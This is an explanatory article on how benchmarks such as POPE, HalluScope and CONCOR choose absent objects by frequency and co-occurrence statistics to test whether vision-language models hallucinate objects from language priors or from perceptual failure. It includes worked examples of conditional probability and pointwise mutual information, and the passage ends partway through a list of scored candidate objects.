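# Choosing absent objects by frequency and co-occurrence to test for language priors in object hallucination

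## What a test with expected and unexpected absent objects is meant to show

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. One common error is object hallucination, in which the model describes an object as present in an image when it is not. A standard way to measure this is to ask yes/no questions about absent objects, some picked at random and others because they would fit the scene. Models tend to answer "yes" more often for the objects that fit, and many researchers take this as a sign that the answers come from expectation rather than from the picture. That inference is plausible, but objects that fit a scene also differ from random ones in ways other than being expected.

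### The parts of a vision-language model

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides these models into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, usually one list per small patch. A connector, called a "cross-modal alignment network" in the paper, converts those lists into the language model's input format. The language model then processes the converted image together with the question and produces the answer one word or word fragment at a time. In the 2023 version of LLaVA, an open model that much of this literature uses, the encoder came from CLIP, a pair of image and text networks that OpenAI trained to match photographs with their captions. The connector was a linear layer, and the language model was LLaMA with 13 billion parameters.

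Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align the two on captioned images, then fine-tune the combined model on instructions and questions about images. At each stage, the model can learn which things go together. For example, tables and chairs appear together in the text used to train the language model, in the photographs used to train the encoder, and in the fine-tuning data.

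### Two routes to the same wrong answer

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) uses a photograph of a table with no chair in it. Suppose the table is a dining table, and a model answers "yes" when asked whether there is a chair in the image. The right answer is "no", so the question is a negative. A question about the table would be a positive, because its right answer is "yes".

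A model may report a chair that isn't in the image because dining tables nearly always come with chairs in its training data. Or there may be a dark shape behind the table, such as a folded pushchair, that the encoder represents too much like a chair for the rest of the model to tell them apart. The answer is the same word in both cases, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

A learned expectation that an object is present because of what else is in the scene is a *co-occurrence prior*, wherever in the model it is stored. A *perceptual failure* is an error that arises because the visual features do not distinguish the object's presence from its absence. The two are less separate than the definitions make them sound. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, treat a yes/no question as a problem of estimating a probability from two sources, the region of the image where the object is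 and the surrounding context, and they argue that context takes over when the local evidence is weak. Bayes' rule gives a simple version of the idea:

$$\frac{P(\text{chair}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{no chair}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{chair}\mid\text{scene})}{P(\text{no chair}\mid\text{scene})}\times\frac{P(\text{local pixels}\mid\text{chair, scene})}{P(\text{local pixels}\mid\text{no chair, scene})}$$

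In an invented example, the scene favours a chair by 4 to 1 and the pixels favour its absence by 3 to 1. The odds are then 4 to 3 for a chair, so a model that followed the rule would wrongly answer "yes". With pixels of the same quality, it would safely answer "no" about an elephant, which the scene makes a thousand times likelier to be absent than present. It would also answer "no" about the chair if the pixels were sharp enough to favour absence by 100 to 1. The wrong "yes" therefore needed both a strong expectation and poor visual evidence, and it is a bit artificial to ask which of the two was *the* cause. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly allows for a third verdict, an interaction of prior and perception.

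(Nor is the prior a defect in itself. Small or half-hidden objects are often identifiable only from their surroundings, for people as well as machines. A model without any such expectations would probably miss a good many real chairs.)

A *language prior* is the part of a co-occurrence prior that comes from the language model rather than the vision encoder. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but they shouldn't, because systems with no language model have co-occurrence priors too. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) studies image classifiers, which only label photographs. A typical classifier whose training pictures of skateboards mostly include a person comes to rely on the person, and fails to recognise a skateboard on its own. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) reports a stronger effect for objects such as a computer mouse, which are hard to detect but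 usually appear next to something easy to detect. The classifiers usually gave such an object a higher score when it was masked and its surroundings were visible than when its surroundings were masked and it was visible.

How much of the hallucination in a full vision-language model starts in the encoder is disputed. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 83.33% accuracy for CLIP alone on a set of questions with randomly chosen absent objects, against 91.33% for LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder. This suggests that the encoder is a source of error. *NoLan* (2026) examines only the questions on which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, also with randomly chosen objects, and reports that the encoder alone judged the object's presence accurately in most of them. Both results can be true, since an encoder can be less accurate on average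 than the full model and still be right on many of the questions the full model gets wrong.

### The evidence from captions

Researchers suspected that models name absent objects because they expect them well before they had yes/no tests for this, and their evidence came mostly from one collection of photographs, Microsoft COCO ("Common Objects in Context"). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 images of everyday scenes and paid crowd workers to mark the objects in them. They chose 91 classes of object but released only 80 in 2014. They left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many to outline, mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because they were too ambiguous, blenders and hair brushes because they were too rare, and plates and desks because they were too easy to confuse with bowls and dining tables. The 80 classes became the usual list of objects in hallucination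 research.

COCO suits the purpose because its images are crowded. They contain 3.5 object classes on average, and only a tenth contain just one. This is partly because Lin and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", since a search for "dog" alone tends to return portraits of dogs. COCO's counts of which objects appear together therefore reflect this search strategy as well as which objects are found together in places like kitchens and streets.

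Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, were early to separate the two routes. They trained one model to predict COCO objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word of a caption from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions better matched a captioning system's mistakes. In one example, the system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". Among five variants of one captioning system, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the language model's predictions. This suggests that language priors contributed to the errors, but a match with the image model isn't clear evidence that the system misread the image, because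 image classifiers also learn which objects occur together.

The study behind today's tests is the one by Li, Du and colleagues. Its hypothesis was that vision-language models hallucinate objects that are frequent in their fine-tuning data, or that often accompany the objects in the picture. Since developers had built much of that data from COCO images, the researchers used COCO's own counts as a stand-in. They collected captions of COCO images from four models (mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4), listed the hallucinated objects, and computed a "hit ratio":

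$$\mathrm{HR}_A@k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{Hit}@k(i)}{\mathrm{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

Here Hallucinated(*i*) is the number of hallucinated objects in the caption of image *i*, Hit@*k*(*i*) is how many of those are among the *k* most frequent classes in COCO, and *n* is the number of images. If a caption mentions a chair, a cup and a toaster that aren't in the image, and only the chair and the cup are in the top ten, the fraction for that image in HR<sub>A</sub>@10 is 2/3. The fraction is undefined when a caption has no hallucinated objects, so the average only makes sense over images with at least one. A second ratio, HR<sub>C</sub>@*k*(*o*), is calculated the same way for images that contain some object *o*, such as a dining table, but a hit is a hallucinated object among the *k* classes that most often appear with *o*.

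| Model | Ten most frequent classes | Thirty most frequent classes | Ten most frequent companions of a dining table | Ten most frequent companions of a chair | Ten most frequent companions of a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| LLaVA | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

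Roughly half of the hallucinated objects, between 0.42 and 0.55, came from COCO's ten most frequent classes. In pictures with a dining table, between 0.56 and 0.66 came from the ten classes that most often appear with one. If hallucinations were spread evenly across all 80 classes, ten classes would account for 0.125 of them, so the ten most frequent had about three to four times their even share. The next twenty had about an even share, and the last fifty about half of one. The pattern held for four models with different connectors and language models.

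It is harder to tell what caused this pattern, because frequent objects would fill such a list under several explanations. One is that captions mention them more often. If a model writes "chair" 1,000 times and "toaster" 50 times, and is wrong one time in ten in both cases, it hallucinates 100 chairs and 5 toasters. Chairs dominate the list even though the model is equally reliable about both. The hit ratio doesn't correct for this because it divides by the number of hallucinated objects, not the number of mentions. Common household objects are also often small, cropped or partly hidden, so a model with poor vision might well misread a blur as a cup more often than as an elephant. Gaps in the annotations would have a similar effect, because annotators have more chances to miss an object that appears in many images.

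The companion ratios have the same problems, and they also mix the effect of co-occurrence with that of overall frequency. Chairs, cups and bottles are common beside dining tables, but they are also common throughout COCO. Some of the 0.56 to 0.66 must therefore come from frequency alone, and the hit ratio can't separate the two effects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports higher co-occurrence scores for captions that contain hallucinated objects than for captions that do not, but this is also a correlation and doesn't establish the cause.

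In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) held that co-occurrence in the training data was the main cause of hallucination in captioning systems, and they tested this by changing the data. They swapped objects in the training captions ("a fork is playing with a dog") until pairings became more even. This required first giving the system a list of object labels alongside the visual features. For a captioning system called UpDown, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 10.1% to 6.4% when they added the labels, and then to between 5.9% and 6.3% when they evened out the pairings. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the system what was in the picture. For another system, AoA, the labels accounted for a smaller share of the improvement (9.1% to 7.1% with labels, then down to 6.2% at best). The researchers attributed most of the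 remaining errors to faulty visual features. These were small captioning systems from before the current generation of models, so the proportions may not carry over, but the results are a reason not to assume that expectation is the main cause of hallucination.

### Holding the image fixed

When a model writes a caption, it selects which objects to mention. Yes/no questions avoid the problem of unequal mentions because the researcher selects the objects, and can ask about an expected one and an unexpected one equally often and in the same words. Both questions can also be about the same photograph, so that only the object differs. Any blur or clutter in the image is then present for both questions, and any general tendency of the model to say "yes" applies to both.

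A *split* is a set of questions whose absent objects were all chosen by one rule. Li, Du and colleagues built three splits into their benchmark POPE, called random, popular and adversarial. The false-positive rate is the share of questions about absent objects to which the model answers "yes". The *split gap* is this rate on a split of expected absent objects minus the rate on the random split. If models answered only from what is visible, and if all absent objects were equally easy to rule out, the gap should be close to zero.

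Khayatan and colleagues tested five models on 3,000 COCO images. For each image, they asked about one present object, one random absent object and one absent object that was likely according to co-occurrence statistics. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly accepted 8.9% of the random objects and 45.4% of the likely ones, a gap of 36.5 percentage points. Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap, with 2.1% and 13.2%. All five models recognised more than 92% of the present objects. The researchers conclude that the models' vision is generally good enough and that learned co-occurrence explains most of the errors on likely objects.

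The first half of that conclusion is uncertain. In one picture of a baseball game, the present object is a baseball bat, the random absent object is a statue, and the likely absent object is a baseball cap. A model that recognized only "baseball game" could answer all three questions from expectation, and it would get the bat and the statue right. High scores on those two questions are therefore weak evidence that the model could have seen that there was no cap. The cap may also have been hard to judge visually. When Khayatan and colleagues used an object detector, Florence-2, to list what was in the picture, it listed a baseball cap, which a later checking step had to remove.

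## Drawing the absent objects: POPE's random, popular and adversarial rules

A baseball cap is more likely than a statue at a baseball game, but a benchmark needs a rule for making this judgement across hundreds of photographs without anyone looking at them. The most widely used rules come from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). They are simple, but the questions they produce do not always match the rules' names.

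### The procedure

Li and colleagues built the standard version from COCO's validation images. The steps are:

1. Choose 500 images at random from those with more than three annotated objects.
2. For the positives, take three objects present in each image and ask about each one, "Is there a ... in the image?"
3. For the negatives, take three of COCO's 80 classes that are absent from the image and ask the same question about each.
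4. Do step 3 three times, with a different rule each time, and leave everything else alone.

Under the *random* rule, the researcher draws the three absent classes at random. Under the *popular* rule, the researcher ranks all classes by frequency, crosses out those in the image and takes the top three that remain. Under the *adversarial* rule, the researcher instead ranks the classes by how often they appear alongside the objects in the image, and again takes the top three that are absent. Each rule produces a split of 3,000 questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes".

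The sources differ on two details that matter for rebuilding the test. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), a study of the benchmark's labels, gives the threshold in step 1 as at least three objects rather than more than three. The POPE paper defines popular objects by their frequency in the whole dataset, but the notes that Li and colleagues published with their code describe counts over the selected images only. The lists of present objects draw on COCO's captions as well as its outlines.

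In either case, the counts describe the test photographs, not the data from which a model learned its priors. The difference was probably small for the models of 2023, which had been fine-tuned largely on COCO images. For a model with undisclosed training data, COCO's counts are only a guess at its priors.

The question wording is the same throughout, and Li and colleagues checked whether it mattered by trying four versions on LLaVA. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of positives that get a "yes"). The four scores lay between 66.7 and 68.7, and the researchers concluded that the test is stable. However, LLaVA answered "yes" to over 95% of the questions on the random split, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 automatically. The wording had very little room to make a difference, so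 a model with more balanced answers would have been a better check. (The adversarial questions also contain a misprint: those that need "an", such as the ones about umbrellas and oranges, ask about "the imange".)

### One photograph under the three rules

The first photograph in the published adversarial split is COCO image 310196. Its three positives are a snowboard, a person and skis.

Suppose the photograph contains four of the 80 classes. The random split draws three of the 76 absent classes, so each has a 3 in 76 chance of selection, or about 4%. Most of the objects drawn won't suit the scene, such as broccoli or a sheep, although one that does can come up by chance.

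For the popular split, the most frequent class is "person". This photograph has a person in it, so the rule skips that class and takes the three most frequent absent ones, which are likely to be everyday things such as dining tables and chairs. The skiing scene affects the choice only by excluding the objects it contains.

The adversarial negatives for this photograph are a backpack, a car and a dog. It isn't obvious how the rule selects them, because the paper doesn't specify how to combine the co-occurrence counts when several objects are present. For example, cars often appear with people but hardly ever with skis. One could add up a car's counts with all the objects present, average them, or take the largest.

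The published questions seem to follow a simpler rule. Each positive is followed by a negative, which is the object that most often appears with that positive, skipping any that are in the image or already used. In this photograph, the backpack follows the snowboard, the car follows the person, and the dog follows the skis. Among the first 50 images, 36 have "person" as a positive. The next question is about a car in 25 of these and about a dining table in the other 11. In nine of those 11, the questions for the image already include a car, as either a positive or a negative.

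This would also explain the dog. In three other photographs among the first 50, the question after "skis" is about a snowboard. In this photograph the snowboard is present and the backpack is already in use, so the choice comes from further down the list for skis. If the researchers had added up the counts, a dining table would very probably have ranked above the dog, since it seems to appear with people more often than anything except a car, and COCO has far more people than skis.

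An "adversarial" object is therefore one that fits *some* object in the photograph, but it may not fit the scene. In one photograph, the positives are a knife, a person and a cake, and the question after "person" is about a car. In seven of the 50 images, the positives include a car and one of the negatives is a dining table. A street gives a model little reason to expect a dining table, so questions like these probably make the gap between the splits smaller than it would be if every absent object suited the whole picture.

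*What Makes “Good” Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) argues that POPE chooses absent objects using class-level statistics and overlooks information specific to the image. It also argues that the benchmark has become less effective as models have improved.

Lecture slides on the benchmark, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in LVLMs*, give a full set of negatives for a photograph with a person, a bicycle and a bus:

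| Rule | Absent objects |
|---|---|
| Random | Sheep, broccoli, tennis racket |
| Popular | Dining table, chair, cup |
| Adversarial | Dining table, motorcycle, truck |

The motorcycle and the truck are good examples of the absent objects the adversarial rule is meant to select, because one would expect to see them near a bus. The dining table is on both the popular and adversarial lists, which are meant to contain expected objects, although one wouldn't expect to see it near a bus.

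### Only the negatives change

Neuhaus and Hein point out that all three splits use the same images and positives. In their results, InternVL2.5-26B, an open vision-language model, correctly answered "yes" to 1,402 of the 1,500 positives in every split. It wrongly answered "yes" to 60 negatives in the random split, 229 in the popular split and 361 in the adversarial split.

Using the same positives in every split is a good feature of the design, because a model's failure to recognise objects that are present can't cause a difference between its scores on two splits. However, a researcher who pools the splits into one set of 9,000 questions counts every positive three times.

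The repetition also gives a rough idea of how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Li and colleagues report that MiniGPT-4 recognised 82.7% of the positives in the random split, 82.4% in the popular split and 83.3% in the adversarial split. The positive questions were identical, so differences of up to a percentage point are presumably noise.

### The same few classes

The first 50 images of the adversarial split have 150 negatives between them. Seven classes account for 93 of these:

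| Absent object | Questions out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Car | 27 |
| Dining table | 21 |
| Person | 12 |
| Handbag | 10 |
| Cup | 9 |
| Truck | 8 |
| Chair | 6 |
| 26 other classes together | 57 |

Only 33 of COCO's 80 classes appear. A random draw of the same size would include nearly 70 on average, with about two questions for each.

The concentration follows from ranking by raw counts. Let $n(a)$ be the number of images that contain object $a$, $n(a,b)$ the number that contain both $a$ and $b$, and $N$ the total number of images. Then

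$$n(a,b)=r(a,b)\times\frac{n(a)\,n(b)}{N}$$

where $r(a,b)$ is how many times more often the two appear together than they would by chance. If no objects had any tendency to appear together, $r$ would be 1 for every pair, and the companions of $a$ would simply be in order of their overall frequency $n(b)$. The adversarial rule would then pick the same objects as the popular rule. A rare object can only rank above a common one if its association with $a$ is strong enough to make up for its rarity.

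Suppose that 250 of 500 images contain a person, 80 contain a car and 15 contain skis, and that every photograph of skis has a person in it. Skis then appear with people twice as often as chance predicts, which is the most that is possible when half of all images contain a person. Cars appear with people only as often as chance predicts, in 40 images. The car still wins by 40 to 15. (Other formulas, such as pointwise mutual information, correct for overall frequency.)

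The popular rule is even narrower. If an image contains *m* classes, the top three absent ones must lie within the first *m* + 3 places on the frequency list. With five classes present, the rule can't go below eighth place, and it reaches eighth only if all five are in the top seven. Two photographs that both contain a person and none of the next three classes will get the same three negatives, even if one is of a ski slope and the other of a zoo.

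The two rules must therefore produce some of the same questions. At least 36 of the first 50 images contain a person, so "person" is the most frequent class among them. The popular rule must therefore produce a question about a person for every image without one. The adversarial rule did so for 12 of the 50 images, so those 12 questions should be in both splits, with the same images and wording. Cars and dining tables are also among COCO's most frequent classes, so many of the 48 questions about them are likely to be in both splits too.

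This limits what one can learn by comparing popular with adversarial scores. The popular split is supposed to measure the effect of overall frequency, and the adversarial split the effect of co-occurrence. To the extent that the two splits contain the same questions, a model will get similar scores on both, so doing about equally badly on them doesn't show that co-occurrence adds nothing to the effect of frequency.

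The concentration also affects the comparison with the random split, because a problem with a single class can look like a general effect of expectation. Dining tables are 14% of these adversarial negatives but would be only a little over 1% of random ones, and desks are easy to mistake for them. Suppose a model applies the term "dining table" to desks and counters, and so wrongly accepts half of all absent dining tables but only 5% of other absent objects. Its false-positive rate would be about 11.3% on the adversarial split and 5.6% on the random split. This gap of nearly six points would come entirely from the model's loose use of the term, with no contribution from the rest of the scene. Reporting the false-positive rate separately for each class would reveal this.

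The 500 photographs contain too few examples of rare objects to give a reliable ranking for them. In one of the first 50 images, the positives include both "teddy bear" and "bear", and the question after "bear" is about a couch. Presumably most of the bears in the selected photographs were toys. The pairing reflects a real pattern in the labels but has little to do with live bears.

### Other photographs and automatic labels

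Many photograph collections don't list the objects in each image. To extend POPE to these, Li and colleagues used SEEM, a segmentation model that divides an image into regions and names what is in them. They built versions from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images that require knowledge of the world, and GQA, a set that requires reasoning about what is visible. They also built a second COCO version with SEEM's labels, which can be compared with the human labels.

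In these versions, models also mostly did worst on the adversarial split and best on the random split, but the COCO scores were lower with SEEM's labels. On the adversarial split, MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 71.4 to 62.7, and that of InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, from 78.5 to 72.0. The researchers attribute the lower scores to SEEM's more detailed labels, which they say make the questions harder.

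F1 hides an important difference between the two models. The false-positive rate can be worked out from the published accuracy and recall, because exactly half of the questions are positives:

$$\text{false-positive rate}=1+\text{recall}-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

| Model | Images and labels | Random split | Adversarial split | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | COCO, human labels | 27.0% | 50.1% | 23.1 |
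| MiniGPT-4 | COCO, SEEM labels | 16.9% | 40.1% | 23.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | A-OKVQA, SEEM labels | 18.3% | 38.3% | 20.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | GQA, SEEM labels | 15.9% | 29.5% | 13.6 |
| InstructBLIP | COCO, human labels | 16.5% | 44.6% | 28.1 |
| InstructBLIP | COCO, SEEM labels | 22.9% | 71.1% | 48.1 |
| InstructBLIP | A-OKVQA, SEEM labels | 25.5% | 66.1% | 40.6 |
| InstructBLIP | GQA, SEEM labels | 25.8% | 65.0% | 39.2 |

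MiniGPT-4 hallucinated less on the SEEM version of COCO, but its F1 fell because it recognised only 64.0% of the adversarial split's positives, down from 83.3%. InstructBLIP recognised slightly more of the positives than before, but its false-positive rate on the adversarial split rose from 44.6% to 71.1%. Switching to SEEM's labels didn't change the gap between splits for MiniGPT-4, but widened it by 20 points for InstructBLIP.

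It is hard to say why the two models reacted so differently. SEEM's labels change which objects can serve as positives and which as negatives, and possibly also which images have enough objects to qualify. An object that SEEM misses, or calls by another name, can become a negative although it is in plain view, and a model that correctly reports it then gets the blame. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SEEM's labels may diverge from human ones. At the very least, a gap on A-OKVQA or GQA shouldn't be compared directly with a gap on the human-labelled COCO version, since both the photographs and the source of the labels are different. The SEEM version of COCO is a fairer comparison. (InstructBLIP's A-OKVQA results need extra caution, because its developers had used that collection in training.)

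Li and colleagues also tested BLIP, a smaller and older type of vision-language model with no large language model attached, on A-OKVQA and GQA. By the same calculation, its gap was 17.3 points on A-OKVQA and 15.0 on GQA, similar to MiniGPT-4's 20.0 and 13.6. A gap of this size therefore doesn't require a large language model, which is evidence against using the gap to measure what the large language model contributes. The result doesn't rule out language priors, because BLIP has a text component that could supply some expectations.

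### Searching for negatives without a frequency table

POPE's questions are limited to classes on a fixed list, and they all use the same wording. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead used language models to write about 29,500 questions whose correct answer is a negative pronoun or similar word, such as "none". An example would be "What is the dog carrying?" when the dog is carrying nothing.

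All ten models they tested got fewer than 10% of these questions right. This is far worse than most results on POPE, but the tasks aren't equivalent. A question that begins with "what" implies that there is something to name, and a model may name something even if it would have answered "no" to "Is the dog carrying anything?" The low scores therefore reflect both object hallucination and a tendency to accept the premise of a question. Lovenia and colleagues also found that the risk of hallucination was higher for objects relevant to the scene, for questions with varied vocabulary, and for types of question with a wide scope. The first finding matches the pattern in POPE and shows it in a different question format.

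POPE takes a photograph and picks an absent object from a table of counts, while *DASH*, by Augustin and colleagues (2025), searches for images on which models make systematic errors. This search can find associations that no list of 80 classes would contain. DASH-B, a benchmark built from it, has a similar design to POPE, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend it as a complement because its negatives are harder. Even after corrections to POPE's labels, many current models answer more than 90% of both its positives and negatives correctly, which makes the models hard to distinguish.

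Choosing images because models get them wrong finds perceptual failures as well as errors of expectation. A high error rate on those images is a result of the selection, and explaining it requires a separate measure of how expected each object was. POPE's rules have many faults, but they select objects without using any model's answers, so a high error rate on those objects is at least evidence about the models.

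## Choosing how to measure co-occurrence

POPE's adversarial rule ranks absent objects by how many photographs they share with an object in the image, which leads to many questions about cars and dining tables. Later benchmarks use other scores, some of which rank the same absent objects in the opposite order. The choice of score therefore affects what a gap between splits can mean.

### Joint counts and conditional probabilities

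Let $a$ be an object in the photograph and $o$ a candidate for the absent object. The simplest score is the joint count $n(a,o)$, the number of images that contain both. Dividing it by $n(a)$, the number that contain $a$, gives a conditional probability, the share of images with $a$ that also contain $o$:

$$C(a,o)=\frac{n(a,o)}{n(a)}$$

Dividing each joint count by the number of images containing the known object doesn't change the ranking if the photograph has only one known object, because every candidate's count is divided by the same number. It can change the ranking when there are several. Suppose a photograph contains a person and a toaster, and the collection has 5,000 images with people and 20 with toasters. If one adds up joint counts, the toaster can contribute at most 20 to any candidate's total, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how often candidates appear with people.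 If one adds up conditional probabilities instead, each object can contribute at most 1.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, combine the conditional probabilities in two ways. CONCOR is a multiple-choice benchmark for testing decoding methods that are meant to reduce hallucination. Each question shows a COCO image and offers five objects, and in the basic version only one of them is present. To choose the other four, the researchers calculate each absent object's mean and maximum over the objects labelled in the image, $a_1,\dots,a_k$:

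$$\text{mean}(o)=\frac{C(a_1,o)+\dots+C(a_k,o)}{k}\qquad\qquad \text{maximum}(o)=\max\{C(a_1,o),\dots,C(a_k,o)\}$$

One wrong option is the object with the highest maximum, one has the highest mean, one has the lowest mean, and one is a random draw from the rest. For COCO image 37900, whose labels are a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, the four are a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink:

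| Object in the photograph | Images that contain it | Person | Dining table | Zebra | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 1,832 | 0.904 | 0.054 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Book | 1,828 | 0.415 | 0.203 | 0.000 | 0.048 |
| Cell phone | 1,695 | 0.790 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Knife | 1,410 | 0.531 | 0.617 | 0.001 | 0.112 |
| Mean | | 0.660 | 0.256 | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| Maximum | | 0.904 | 0.617 | 0.001 | 0.112 |

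"Person" has the highest maximum, 0.904, because 90% of images with a backpack also include a person. It also has the highest mean, so the dining table, with a mean of 0.256, is chosen only because "person" is already taken. Most of the dining table's score comes from the knife, since only about 5% of images with a backpack include a dining table. The score doesn't depend on whether the knife is part of a place setting or a camping kit.

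In principle, the maximum selects an object that often appears with any one object in the photograph, while the mean selects one that often appears with several. The difference seems to matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues report that a model with ordinary decoding answered 58.2% of questions correctly when the wrong options were chosen by the maximum and 59.1% when they were chosen by the mean, compared with 70.6% when they were chosen at random.

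Both rules always take the top-ranked object, which is one reason such tests repeatedly use the same few classes. *THRONE* (2024), which uses co-occurrence to choose absent objects for training data, draws them at random instead. For each object present, it converts the joint counts with all absent classes into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up each absent class's shares across the objects present, raises the totals to the tenth power, and draws six classes with probabilities proportional to the results. A class with twice the total of another is about a thousand times as likely to be drawn on any one draw, but a class with a 10% higher total is only 2.6 times as likely, so there is some variety when totals are close.

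### Why frequent classes come first

Dividing the earlier formula for joint counts by $n(a)$ shows that conditional probability also favours frequent classes:

$$C(a,o)=r(a,o)\times\frac{n(o)}{N}$$

Here $r(a,o)$ is again the ratio to chance, and $n(o)/N$ is the share of all images that contain $o$. If half of all photographs contain a person, then "person" has a conditional probability of 0.5 given any unrelated object. On that assumption, the knives in the table appear with people about as often as chance predicts, and the books appear with people less often. Even so, the conditional probability of "person" given "book" is twice that of "dining table" given "book".

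The same problem affects *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about scanned rooms. It lists objects from most to least hallucinated, finds that their conditional probabilities fall along the list, and takes this as a sign that co-occurrence causes hallucination. But the list includes "floor" and "wall", which have high conditional probabilities with everything because they are in nearly every room. Frequency alone could therefore produce the same trend.

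### Pointwise mutual information

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) removes the effect of frequency by keeping only the ratio to chance, usually as a logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,o)=\log_2\frac{P(a,o)}{P(a)\,P(o)}=\log_2\frac{N\,n(a,o)}{n(a)\,n(o)}=\log_2 r(a,o)$$

PMI is zero when two objects appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and in base 2 each extra point means twice as often. The invented counts below are for a collection of 10,000 photographs, 400 of which contain a knife. (The text below explains the last column.)

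| Absent object | Images with it | Images with it and a knife | Conditional probability given a knife | Ratio to chance | PMI | Normalised PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5,000 | 240 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Dining table | 1,000 | 160 | 0.40 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| Fork | 250 | 100 | 0.25 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.50 |
| Corkscrew | 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 25 | 4.64 | 0.35 |

PMI exactly reverses the order that conditional probability gives. Moving "person" to the bottom improves the ranking, since people are only weakly associated with knives in these counts. Putting the corkscrew at the top doesn't improve it, because the corkscrew's score depends on a single photograph. If an annotator had missed that corkscrew, it would have no score, whereas missing one fork would hardly have changed the fork's ratio.

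This is worse than ordinary noise, because choosing the highest score favors classes that scored high by chance. Suppose the collection also has 200 classes that appear in one photograph each and have no connection with knives. Since 4% of the photographs contain a knife, about eight of these classes will appear with one by chance. All eight would have a PMI of 4.64 and rank above the fork. A class that appears in half of all photographs can't have a PMI above 1, however strong its association with knives, because it can't appear with them more than twice as often as chance predicts.

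Researchers often combine several remedies. One is to ignore pairs with low counts. Another is *normalised PMI*, which divides PMI by $-\log_2 P(a,o)$ so that it lies between −1 and 1. This divisor is larger for pairs that rarely appear together, so it lowers the corkscrew's score more than the fork's, and the fork ranks first in the table. The corkscrew still ranks slightly above the dining table, so normalised PMI still needs a minimum count.

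*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses both remedies to study how well models recognise objects that appear with unusual companions. It computes normalised PMI for all pairs of COCO's 80 classes from 117,266 training images. A toaster and a microwave score high, a toaster and a car score low, and a toaster and a giraffe never appear together. For each class, the study treats the top fifth of its companions as typical and the bottom fifth as atypical, and a typical companion must share at least five training images with the class. The models did worse when the companions were atypical, but the study only tested recognition of objects that were present, so it doesn't show whether models wrongly report a typical companion that is absent.

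A third remedy is smoothing, which means adding a constant to the counts before calculating the ratio. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) counts words in captions and drops every word that appears 10,000 times or fewer. It then adds 1 to each pair's count and 10,000 to each single word's count. The larger constant roughly doubles the counts of the rarest remaining words and hardly changes those of common words, so it lowers the PMI of rare words relative to the rest. Adding 1 to each pair's count avoids taking the logarithm of zero, so pairs that never appear together also get a score.

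Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, use a filter based on conditional probabilities instead. They make absent objects by editing things out of photographs, so they need pairs that normally go together. They count pairs in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed labels, and keep a pair if it meets both of these conditions:

$$n(a,o)\ge 50\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max\!\left(\frac{n(a,o)}{n(a)},\ \frac{n(a,o)}{n(o)}\right)\ge 0.2$$

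The second condition uses the larger of the two conditional probabilities, because otherwise the filter could discard a rare object that almost always accompanies a common one. In the invented table, the corkscrew fails on the minimum count, and the fork and the dining table pass. The filter therefore excludes rare pairs, but it can still let through a class that is merely frequent. "Person" passes because 60% of the images with a knife contain a person, although chance alone would give 50%.

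### Adding up PMI over a scene

HalluScope, the benchmark by Khayatan and colleagues that includes the missing baseball cap, scores each candidate by its PMI with everything in the picture:

$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(\mathrm{PMI}(a_i,o),\,0\big)$$

In the baseball photograph, the verified objects are a belt, sunglasses, a baseball bat, a person and a chair. The ten highest-scoring candidates, in order, are:

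1. baseball player
2. baseball cap
3. mound (baseball)
4. baseball base
5. baseball
6. baseball glove
7. knee pad
8. sports uniform
9. wristlet
10. power outlet

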